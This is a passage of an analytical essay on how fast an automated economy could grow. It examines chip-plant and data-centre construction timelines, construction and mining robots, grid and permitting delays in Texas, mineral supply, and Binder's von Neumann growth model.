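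The timetable is ambitious. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab обретает формы* (2026) gives May or June 2027 for a first working test chip from Austin and the third quarter of 2028 for mass production, without naming a source for either date. From December 2026, the main plant would have about 20 months to reach mass production. American fabs of the 2010s took an average of 30 months just to start production, and TSMC allows about four years for its project one county away.

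Terafab's budget is also small for its goal. The first phase costs $16.8 billion, and a filing in May put the total at $55 billion, possibly rising to $119 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that every 20,000 wafers a month of capacity costs $25–35 billion. At that rate, $119 billion would buy 68,000–95,000 wafers a month, while the largest fabs already exceed 200,000. Terafab would also need EUV machines for the processes it plans to use, and ASML doesn't expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

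Musk has even less control over access to chipmaking experience. Intel is a partner. TSMC has discussed using some of the plant's capacity, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said TSMC would have to run any such fab. Musk insists that his own companies will build and operate the plant, although he has not ruled out leasing parts of it to TSMC. Some of the chips are intended for Tesla's Optimus robots, and the companies expect the plant's first phase to create at least 3,000 jobs for people.

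## Building data centres and their power supply

Finished chips can't be used until they have a building, electricity and cooling. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $50 billion and can bring in about $40 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. At that rate, each month of delay costs the owner about $3.3 billion in revenue. Nvidia sells much of the equipment, so Huang has reason to overstate the returns, but even half that revenue would explain why developers pay so much to build quickly.

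### From bare ground to working computers

A developer first secures land, permits and a power supply. The grid operator studies whether its lines and power stations can meet the extra demand, and this study can take longer than construction. Excavators then level the site and dig trenches for foundations, drains and cables. Crews pour the concrete floor, put up a steel frame and add the walls and roof.

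The shell is simple compared with what goes inside and around it. Electricians install transformers, switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers), batteries and backup generators. Pipefitters connect pumps and cooling units. Other crews then bolt down the racks and connect them to power, coolant and the network. Finally, engineers test everything together, which includes cutting the power to check that the backup takes over.

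A large building typically takes one to two years from earthwork to first use, and a campus opens in stages. Oracle had received six of eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, by September 2026, with a combined 618 megawatts (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

The construction industry lacks more than 500,000 skilled workers, according to an estimate cited in Fast Company's *This simple robot could drastically speed up data center construction*. The article also cites a survey by the Associated General Contractors of America that found labour shortages to be the main cause of delays. Bedrock Robotics, a start-up that sells technology for running excavators without operators, says operators are hard to replace because the job takes five years or more to master.

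### Robots on the building site

Bedrock Robotics fits sensors and a computer to an ordinary excavator in less than a day. Bedrock Robotics (2025) reported that its machines had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth at a factory site, where people supervised the excavators and drove the trucks that the excavators loaded. In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that excavators were working without operators at three American sites. One was a water treatment plant, and the company described none of them as a data centre. A site manager still sets the plan, and the volumes in the announcement are project totals, not the amount the robots dug.

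The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* reports Bedrock's claim that its first machines are approaching human productivity, but describes their reliability as unproven. An autonomous excavator that digs no faster than a human-operated one can still finish sooner by working through the night. This would shorten the construction schedule by the full time saved, because crews can't pour foundations until the earthwork is done.

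The best-documented robot in data-centre construction drills holes in the floor to anchor the racks and the frames that carry pipes and cables overhead. A large hall can need more than 10,000 of these holes. The toolmaker DEWALT and the robot maker August Robotics mounted a drill on a wheeled robot that gets the position of each hole from the building's digital plans, drives there, drills and sucks up the dust. DEWALT (2026) reported in January that the robot worked up to ten times faster than traditional methods and had saved 80 weeks across ten projects for one large technology company. By July, according to DEWALT's *Revolutionizing Construction* (2026), it had drilled more than 230,000 holes over 26 construction phases with 99.97% accuracy, and the total time saved had reached 190 weeks.

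The January announcement calls the same ten jobs both "projects" and "phases", so they may not be ten separate data centres. The average saving of seven to eight weeks per phase is believable, because *9 weeks to 9 days* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that marking out and drilling a floor takes eight to nine weeks by hand and seven to nine days with four robots. But DEWALT has added up time saved on drilling, and has not shown that any data centre opened 80 weeks, or even eight weeks, earlier.

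According to the footnotes to DEWALT's *DALE™ The Autonomous Downward Drilling Robot*, four robots took six days to drill about 7,000 holes, which would take a team of ten people seven weeks. The tenfold speed applies only to holes three-quarters of an inch wide and two inches deep, in places where the drill meets no steel reinforcement. At the advertised 80 seconds a hole, four robots would need 39 hours to drill 7,000 holes. The rest of the six days presumably went on larger holes, blocked areas and time when the robots weren't running.

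People upload the plans, set up a station that guides the drilling robots and control the fleet from a tablet, according to Equipment World's *DeWalt Debuts Hole-Drilling Autonomous Robot “Boris” for Data Center Construction*. They also fit the anchors afterwards, a job that Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) lists as one robots might do next. Fast Company's statement that the robots drilled "without human involvement" is therefore true at most of the drilling itself. Robots have also begun to drill overhead, which is harder on workers' bodies. JTC's *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation* describes one that finds its targets with cameras but still needs an operator.

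Layout robots print the plan on the floor so that crews know where to put walls, pipes and racks. By January 2026, August's Lionel robot had marked more than 300 million square feet, accurate to within an eighth of an inch. August designed it for exhibition halls as well as building sites, so much of that area may be unrelated to data centres. Crews still have to build what the robot marks, and the robot will copy any mistake in the plan.

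Solar farms also suit robots because the panels are identical and stand in long, open rows. The American power company AES has developed a robot, Maximo, that lifts heavy panels into place. Electrical crews still have to wire the panels together and connect the farm to the grid.

One survey suggests that robots are becoming common on building sites. The trade magazine Contractor reports that 79% of the construction firms surveyed used them in some capacity in 2026, compared with 29% in 2025. But 32% had only tested robots on one or more projects, and the survey counts a firm with one robot the same as a firm with a hundred. The robots described here also don't do most of the electrical and pipe work, where every room is different and workers often have to reach behind something already installed.

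### Moving the work into a factory

Another way to speed up construction is to do less of it on site. On 21 October 2026, Nvidia introduced DSX POD, a design for a container that arrives with its computers, cables and cooling pipes already installed. Each container holds seven Vera Rubin racks with 504 GPUs in total. It weighs about 28 tonnes and can travel by truck on ordinary roads, according to Infobae's *Nvidia reduce de seis meses a 14 días el tiempo de instalación* (2026). Workers on site position the container, connect it to its neighbours and run a final test under heavy load.

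Nvidia says this cuts deployment at a "prepared site" from six months to as little as 14 days. On stage, Huang gave a more cautious estimate, from four to five months down to about one. Nobody has yet shown either result with a customer, because deliveries don't start until early 2027. udn's *輝達推出新世代模組化AI工廠* reports that on 1 December Nvidia named Foxconn's Houston plant as the first that will build the containers.

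Most of the construction work must be finished before a site counts as "prepared". TechRadar's *Nvidia reveals its mega DSX POD modular 'AI factory'* notes that power, cooling capacity and networking must already be in place. The land, permits, level ground and foundations must be ready too. The container includes power distribution for the racks and the pipes that carry heat away from the chips, but not a substation or the outdoor equipment that releases the heat.

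Nvidia also doesn't say how many containers a crew can install in 14 days, and the figure would be far less impressive for one container than for a hundred. On the rough assumption that a rack draws about 200 kilowatts, a container draws 1.4 megawatts and a one-gigawatt campus needs about 700 containers.

DSX POD moves more labour into the factory than it eliminates. The seven racks need roughly 17 kilometres of network cable, which someone in the factory has to install. Robots are much better suited to a factory than to a building site, because the factory builds the same container repeatedly. But Foxconn's robots still had difficulty with cables in the GB300 trial, so people will probably do much of this work at first.

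### Why the whole project speeds up less

Suppose that robots take over 60% of a construction schedule and do that part four times as fast. The other 40% takes as long as before, so the project takes 0.40 + 0.60/4 = 0.55, or 55%, of its original time. In general, if robots do a share *p* of the schedule *s* times as fast, the remaining time is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

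| Share of schedule done by robots | Speed of that part | Time for the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 times as fast | 55% |
| 60% | 10 times as fast | 46% |
| 60% | Instant | 40% |
| 90% | 4 times as fast | 32.5% |

Once robots do their part four times as fast, giving them more of the work helps more than making them faster. If robots could do 60% of the work on the first project, even infinitely fast ones would complete the project only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

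The published claims look more modest when compared with the schedule of a whole project. The next table uses an illustrative 24-month schedule and assumes that every week saved brings the opening date forward by a week.

| Work | Usual time | Claimed time | Cut in a 24-month schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking out and drilling the floor | 8–9 weeks | 7–9 days | about 7% |
| Installing the computers, by Nvidia's announcement | 6 months | 14 days | about 23% |
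| Installing the computers, by Huang's estimate | 4–5 months | about 1 month | 13–17% |

These savings don't simply add up, because a container that arrives with its racks already installed needs far fewer holes in a floor.

Crews also do many jobs at the same time, so the opening date depends on the longest chain of jobs that must be done in order. Drilling can be part of that chain because, according to Data Center Frontier, late drilling delays the racks, cable trays, cooling equipment and final tests. But if the transformer arrives after the hall is finished, drilling the floor seven weeks sooner only leaves the hall idle for seven more weeks.

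The money at stake depends almost entirely on whether robots help the building open earlier. Oitzman reports that they cut the cost of a hole from more than $60 to around $20, which saves about $280,000 on 7,000 holes. The developer saves only that amount if the opening date doesn't change. If a 100-megawatt building opens seven weeks earlier, Huang's figures imply more than $500 million in extra revenue.

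### Power equipment and the grid queue

Data centre buildings are often finished before their power supply is ready. Electricity reaches a data centre at high voltage, and transformers step it down in stages. Large transformers are slow to make because factories often design them to order and skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand. The supply of gas turbines is limited because only a few foundries can cast the blades for the hottest part of the engine. By 2025, buyers commonly waited more than two years for a large transformer and often longer for a large gas turbine. Robots on the building site can't shorten either wait. To do that, robots would have to work in the transformer plants and foundries, or build new ones.

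The grid may also need new lines and power stations. In Texas, requests from large users to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had reached 474 gigawatts by August 2026. That is more than five times the grid's record demand of just over 90 gigawatts. About 90% of the projects are data centres.

Most of the data centres in the Texas queue will never be built. At Huang's estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt, 90% of the queue would cost more than $21 trillion. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, has said that much of the load "will not actually come here." Developers can request power in several places and build in only one. A state law passed in 2025 now requires them to disclose duplicate requests within Texas, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and accept being cut off in an emergency.

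ERCOT has started to separate serious projects from speculative ones. To enter Batch Zero, its first group study of large users, most applicants had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt data centre that is $50 million, or 0.1% of its cost, so the requirement deters applicants with no money more than those with doubtful plans. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT excluded 373 projects with 302 gigawatts of demand and conditionally placed 204 projects in the top tier. Those 204 projects total 66.4 gigawatts, almost three-quarters of the grid's record demand.

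Developers can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. Kern finds that the projects under construction in Texas tend to have both a customer and their own power supply, and cites a gas plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no connection to the grid. Developers who do this still have to wait for turbines, and they need an air-pollution permit.

### Permission to build

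A government can quickly stop data centre construction even when the money and machines are available. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the ERCOT grid. Developers had to disclose information including their water and power use, tax breaks, owners and plans to limit noise (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). The same day, ERCOT halted Batch Zero and approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026).

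The pause had large gaps. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exemptions: projects under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power and don't need the grid, and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory. Abbott narrowed the second exemption on 21 September, when he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

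Campaign groups found that the regulator was still clearing some permits despite the order, and it responded by suspending them, shutting down its automated filing system and asking for applications on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. It returned to normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished the audit. The first data-centre permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, Kern writes, citing Politico.

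The grid pause lasted longer. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT planned to finish its audit by 10 December and present the results a week later. It also asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their individual answers, but by 3 December the developers of only six had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new laws. She takes office on 19 January 2027.

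Opposition in Texas comes from both parties and concerns water, pollution and the reliability of the grid. FOX 4's *NVIDIA breaks ground on Fort Worth "AI factory"* reports that in July five council members in Fort Worth, where Nvidia's suppliers are expanding, called for a temporary ban on new data centres. Robots could help with a few of these complaints, for example by building cooling systems that use less water, but they can't overcome residents' reluctance to live near a data centre.

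Robot crews could make it harder for developers to win local support. Oracle's representatives have promised 1,000 long-term jobs in Abilene, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100, according to Kern. Oracle's representatives also say the city will collect about $30 million a year from the project, even after a tax break, but rents there have risen by nearly 50%. Developers can now also offer a town a couple of years of well-paid construction work. Robot crews would take away most of that work, so developers would have to win people over with tax revenue instead.

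## Mining, refining and transport

The materials in a data centre start as rock, ore or oil. AI hardware and its power supply need large quantities of concrete, steel, copper, aluminium and silicon. Steel is used in the frames of buildings, in racks and in machine tools. Copper carries current in cables, transformers and motors, while power lines and heat sinks are mostly aluminium. Silicon is the raw material for chips and solar panels.

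Other materials matter even though only tiny amounts are used. The strong magnets in robot motors contain several rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. Gallium goes into chips that convert voltages efficiently. It is a by-product of aluminium production, so its supply depends on how many alumina refineries install equipment to recover it. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of high-purity quartz, because impurities in the crucible would contaminate the silicon. Most of this quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene stopped production for several weeks in 2024.

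### Mines without drivers

Haulage is the most automated job in mining. In an open-pit mine, shovels load broken rock into huge trucks, which carry it to a crusher or a waste heap. A driverless truck navigates using satellite positioning and a digital map, and stops if its radar or laser sensors detect an obstacle. Software assigns each truck its next load and tracks every other vehicle in the area.

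The research firm GlobalData counted 3,832 driverless haul trucks at work in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier, according to Mining Technology. China had 2,090 of them and accounted for 87% of the increase. Australia had 1,024, Canada 344 and Chile 208.

The same report forecasts close to 5,000 autonomous mining trucks by the end of 2030, which already looks too low. The Chinese company EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000, according to Skillings. *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives more than 1,900 for CiDi, another Chinese company. Komatsu, which sold the first commercial system in 2008, has commissioned 1,000 trucks of the largest class, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. Together, the three suppliers' figures come to more than 5,900. These are the companies'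 own cumulative totals, so some of the trucks may have been retired or may not yet be in use.

Productivity figures also come mostly from the companies. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Western Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes without drivers, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*. The first 100 million tonnes took over three years and the latest 100 million took five months, mainly because the fleet grew. The recent pace works out at about 8,400 tonnes per truck per day. Roy Hill's figures don't compare these trucks with ones driven by people. Rio Tinto, another mining company, estimated that each of its driverless trucks ran about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, at around 15% lower cost.

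Mine haulage suits automation because the operator controls who enters the site and the routes are short. Roy Hill's fleet covered 12.1 million kilometres. If the average load was 240 tonnes, the average round trip was about six kilometres.

Rio Tinto runs its iron ore mines in the Pilbara region largely from Perth, about 1,500 km away. Controllers there supervise trucks, rigs that position themselves and drill on their own, and ore trains with no one on board.

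People still do most of the work that varies from day to day. Blasting crews load explosives into the holes and check for charges that failed to go off. Mechanics change tyres taller than a person, weld cracked steel and rebuild engines. Others operate the shovels and maintain the roads. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes mining companies retraining workers for more digital jobs. But a truck that runs day and night needs about four drivers, so automating Roy Hill's 78 trucks replaces roughly 300 drivers. Automating the remaining jobs would require robots that can repair heavy machinery outdoors, which is much harder than driving a fixed route.

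### Driverless freight

Freight is much further behind. Truck News' *Atlas Energy expands autonomous truck fleet with Kodiak partnership* describes 28 driverless lorries carrying sand to oil and gas wells in Texas and New Mexico. Kodiak, which makes the driving system, calls this the world's largest fleet of driverless big-rig trucks. The lorries logged more than 23,500 driverless hours in the first quarter of 2026, or just over nine hours a day each if all 28 were in service throughout.

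Atlas plans to have 100 driverless lorries by the middle of 2027 and to start using public roads early that year, if regulators agree. Another American company, Aurora, began driverless deliveries on the motorway between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the lorry manufacturer's request. Driverless lorries still need people or other machines to load them, unload them and change burst tyres.

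### Opening a new mine

Automation helps most at existing mines. Opening a new one takes far longer than building a fab or a data centre. Manalo (2023), an analyst at the data company S&P Global, studied 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. They took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production, ranging from six to 32 years. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) shows where the time went.

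| Mines | Exploration and studies | Wait for a construction decision | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 gold | 11.9 years | 1.2 years | 2.1 years | 15.2 years |
| 34 copper | 12.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | 16.2 years |
| 13 nickel | 11.0 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 17.5 years |
| All 127 | 11.9 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 15.7 years |

Robots that could build a mine overnight would therefore shorten the average by only 15%. Permits have no separate column because companies apply for them during both of the first two stages. Permitting can take seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Canada and Australia. Manalo (2024) attributes the wait before construction to permits and finance. For example, the feasibility study for the Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia was finished in 2011, but money was hard to raise and the mine didn't open until 2018.

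These averages overstate how long developing a mine has to take. They are measured from discovery, and a deposit can then sit untouched for years because prices are low or its owner has no money. In an investment boom, companies would drill sooner and banks would lend more readily.

The claim that mines are taking much longer to open may also be overstated. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) finds that lead times have nearly tripled since the 1990s. Its update, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), makes a similar comparison but includes only deposits discovered since 1990. No mine in that sample that opened in the 1990s could have taken more than nine years, so much of the increase may come from the choice of mines. The 2024 study, which includes older discoveries, shows a rise of about 40%, from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 years for those that opened in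 2020–23.

Counting only mines that have opened understates delays because it leaves out those that are stuck. The 2026 update gives an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 years for 29 that have yet to open. In the United States, the three mines in the 127-mine study took 13 years on average. Bonakdarpour and colleagues add ten unopened ones, assume a 2030 start where the owner gives no date, and get an average of 29 years. The delays are real, although the American mining industry's trade association, which has an interest in faster permits, supported their study.

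Prospectors found the Resolution copper deposit in Arizona in 1995, but production may not begin until the mid-2030s. The ore lies a kilometre underground. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, and the project has spent years in court. It cleared its main federal environmental review in March 2026 but still needs state permits. Ecuador's government revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence four months after granting it, following protests by farmers and Indigenous groups about a nearby water source.

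If a robot economy's output doubled every year, it would double almost 16 times while an average mine went from discovery to production, so developers would have to start with known deposits. These hold plenty of copper. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical study behind his essay, puts reserves at 980 million tonnes, compared with roughly 800 million tonnes mined in all of history. But doubling everything people have built would take about another 800 million tonnes, or 35 years of mining at today's rate. Although the machines needed for growth contain only part of that copper, companies would still have to expand or open many mines at once and get permission for each.

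### Refining and export controls

Refineries extract the metal from mined ore. Copper plants crush the rock to powder, float off the copper minerals in a froth, melt the concentrate and purify the metal with an electric current. Aluminium smelters use about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of metal, more than an average American home uses in a year. Rare earths are hard to separate from one another because they react so similarly. A plant dissolves them in acid and passes the solution through hundreds of stages, each separating them slightly more.

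Metal refineries already run mostly under automatic control, so the main work left for robots is maintenance, such as replacing pumps and repairing furnace linings. Automating maintenance would not change where companies refine metals, because labour is too small a part of the cost.

China does most of the refining. Crux Investor, citing the International Energy Agency, puts China's average share at 70% across 19 of 20 strategic minerals and its share of heavy rare earth output at 95%. The Chinese government has used this position in trade disputes. It began requiring export licences for gallium in August 2023, banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. In April 2025 it also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat.

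Robots could help other countries build refineries faster, and export controls give those countries a strong reason to pay for them. In July 2026, the American government ordered defence contractors to stop using critical minerals from China. But a new plant also needs experienced process engineers, years of adjustment and neighbours who will accept its waste. Robot makers outside China would also need Chinese magnets to build the robots. Binder's model doesn't include this obstacle because it assumes that the United States has no foreign trade and can get every material at home.

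### How much depletion would slow growth

Binder accounts for ore getting poorer as miners use up the best deposits. If the share of metal in the ore halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock per tonne of metal, so he assumes it needs twice as much equipment. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy twice the present size, the poorest ore in use would contain about 0.37%, and each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment.

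| Metal | Equipment per tonne, economy 2 times today's size | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 times today's | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The estimate for copper becomes unreliable at ore grades below about 0.1%. At those grades, copper atoms are mostly scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming grains of their own, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before grades fell that low, high copper prices would push manufacturers towards aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Dysprosium has no equally good substitute, since magnets without rare earths are much weaker.

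Binder then calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow if extraction needed more equipment. In his baseline, factories run as intensively as in a national emergency and the economy grows at a rate of 0.788 a year, so output doubles in about ten and a half months.

| Equipment needed for extraction | Growth if this affects copper, nickel, lead and zinc | Iron, gold, silver and other ores | Oil and gas |
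|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.730 |
| 5 times | 0.780 | 0.752 | 0.582 |
| 10 times | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.410 |

Binder expects the cost of mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc to rise two- to threefold over the first few doublings, and that of iron and other ores to rise about 1.5-fold. He estimates that these increases would together reduce growth by about 0.02 a year, adding roughly eight days to the doubling time. The effect is small because he puts mining at only about 1% of output. This convincingly answers the worry that the world will run out of metal, but it treats scarcity purely as a matter of cost, so it leaves out mines that have the money and equipment but no permit.

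Binder's estimates for individual metals leave out gold and silver. One reader of the study calculated that extracting today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. That is an extreme case, because miners would exhaust the remaining ores first. Gold is also less of a problem than this suggests, because electronics firms use a few hundred tonnes a year, while people hold some 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars. The objection is stronger for silver, because industry already uses more than half of the annual supply.

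Oil is a more serious limit. People have extracted 1,572 billion barrels, and Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. He attributes roughly a third of past use, or 500 billion barrels, to making the buildings and machines that exist today. An economy four times as large would need three times as many buildings and machines again, and making them would use up all the remaining oil, leaving none for transport or heating. Natural gas would last longer, since people have used only 16% of it, and coal longer still.

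A reader objected that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, though they would have to make far more of it. The reader also pointed out that construction and manufacturing rely less on oil than on other fossil fuels, and that some of the machines built with past oil have since been scrapped. Both points suggest that Binder's figure of 500 billion barrels is too high. Binder replied that he had only meant to describe the limits of today's production methods, and that there were many substitutes, including hydrogen. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would slow growth in his model but not stop it.

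Mines would have to change too, because most large haul trucks run on diesel. After fuel prices rose in 2026, S&P Global (2026) projected that iron ore would cost 11.3% more to produce than in its baseline forecast, mainly because of higher diesel and shipping costs. The mining company Fortescue plans to stop using fossil fuels at its Australian iron ore operations by 2030 and has agreed to buy 360 driverless battery-electric trucks. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *Fortescue brings battery-electric haulage to Eliwana mine*, the first truck is now at Eliwana, and Fortescue expects to have ten operating by mid-2027.

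## How fast production without human labour could grow

The growth rate of 0.788 a year in Binder's mining estimates comes from a calculation that covers the whole economy. It treats mines, power stations, chip factories and robot makers as one system, and finds the maximum rate at which that system could grow if machines did all the work and their owners reinvested everything. Many economists call this maximum growth rate the von Neumann growth rate, because von Neumann devised the method as well as the self-copying machine.

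### The equation

Suppose that people consume nothing and there is no foreign trade. Output then has three uses. Industries use some of it up, as when a car plant uses steel. Some replaces worn-out machines and buildings, and the rest adds new ones. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, these uses balance when

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gKx*

- *x* lists the yearly output of every industry.
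- *A* gives current inputs, the amount of each product that an industry uses up to make one unit of its own.
- *K* gives capital needs, the machines and buildings an industry must have in place to make one unit a year.
- *D* gives replacement, the part of that capital that wears out each year.
- *I* is the identity matrix. It leaves *x* unchanged, so *Ix* is simply total output.

The left side is the output that remains after current use and replacement. The right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*.

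A hypothetical economy has two industries, one making machines and the other making materials. Making a unit of machines uses up 0.3 units of materials, and making a unit of materials uses up 0.1 units of materials. To make one unit a year, the machine industry needs one machine and the materials industry needs two. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. The economy uses all its materials when it makes three units of machines for every unit of materials.

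| | Machine industry | Materials industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 3 machines | 1 unit of materials | – |
| Materials used up | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Machines in place | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Machines that wear out | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Of the three machines made each year, 0.5 replace old ones and 2.5 add to the five already in place, so *g* = 2.5/5 = 0.5. Each new machine immediately starts helping to make more, so output doubles in 0.693/0.5 = 1.39 years.

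No other mix of the two industries can sustain faster growth. A larger materials industry would produce materials that go unused, and a smaller one would leave the machine makers short. With hundreds of industries, a computer finds the best mix by matrix algebra. The number 1/*g* is the largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*K*, a table of the capital needed by each industry, its suppliers, their suppliers and so on.

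Construction time slows growth. If each machine takes half a year to enter service, the machine makers have to supply an economy that will be *e*^(*g*/2) times as large by then. They make 0.6 machines a year for every machine in place, so the condition becomes (*g* + 0.1) × *e*^(*g*/2) = 0.6. Growth falls to about 0.39 a year, and doubling takes about 1.8 years.

Lags reduce growth more in an economy that would otherwise grow faster. The second row of the next table covers the case where machines run for twice as many hours, make twice as much and still last as many years.

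| | No lag | Half-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Machines run twice as many hours | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

A two-year lag cuts growth by about half in the first row and by more than 60% in the second. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* derives the general rule that, once the lag is long compared with the doubling time, growth rises only with the logarithm of the machines' productivity.

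### Binder's result for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* fills in the equation with official US data on 398 industries for 2017. The capital includes equipment and buildings, plus about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public electric utilities that private firms rely on. Binder then adds two industries, robots and computing, to replace the workforce.

Binder uses the $30,000 robots from his payback estimate, each doing the work of about four people. For computing, he uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A server with eight GPUs can do 30 times that. People work less than a quarter of the hours in a year, so he counts each server as equivalent to 130 people.

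The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. In the tenfold case, both robot bodies and computing cost ten times as much per worker replaced.

| How intensively plant runs | Free labour | Binder's costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| At full capacity on existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
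| Day and night, as in an emergency | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week without a stop | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two rows, because robots can do maintenance quickly, but cutting tools still wear out and equipment still has to cool. These rates assume that machines wear out with time, regardless of how much they are used. If they wore out in proportion to use, the emergency rate would be about 0.025 lower and the theoretical maximum about 0.09 lower.

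The rates come from a 9 May 2026 revision, in which Binder recalibrated the robot and computing industries to be more realistic. The change lowered growth moderately, so quotations from the first version give higher rates.

In the table in Binder's August essay, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25 at today's utilisation. This doesn't support his claim that the increase would not affect growth significantly. Such an increase is plausible for robot bodies, since a $90,000 robot working at 30% of human speed (the bottom of UBTech's range) costs ten times as much per unit of work as the one in the model. The uncertainty is wider for computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. Even so, an economy that doubled every 25 months would grow far faster than any large economy has.

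In an economy growing this fast, machinery makes up 17.1% of American output, compared with 1.1% today. Construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. This shift takes years, as the next section explains. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Altman's proposal would need far more data centres than that, but in Binder's equation any beyond those needed to run the robots add nothing to growth, so they count as consumption, which slows the economy's growth.

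### Delays, energy and consumption

*The AI Industrial Explosion* then adds the main drags on growth one after another.

| Added to the calculation | As today | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital in mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
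| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The lags are one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A six-month lag corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders commit materials gradually and the average beam or pipe sits unused for only half that time. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. In a separate table with slightly longer equipment lags, doubling the lag for buildings from six months to a year cuts growth only from 0.66 to 0.59, because buildings are about half of the capital.

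Consumption matters more. In the two-industry example, if the owners used half of the 2.5 spare machines for their comfort, growth would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the doubling time would double. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, about twice the emergency figure before lags and depletion. With lags and depletion included, the study's figure is 26 months.

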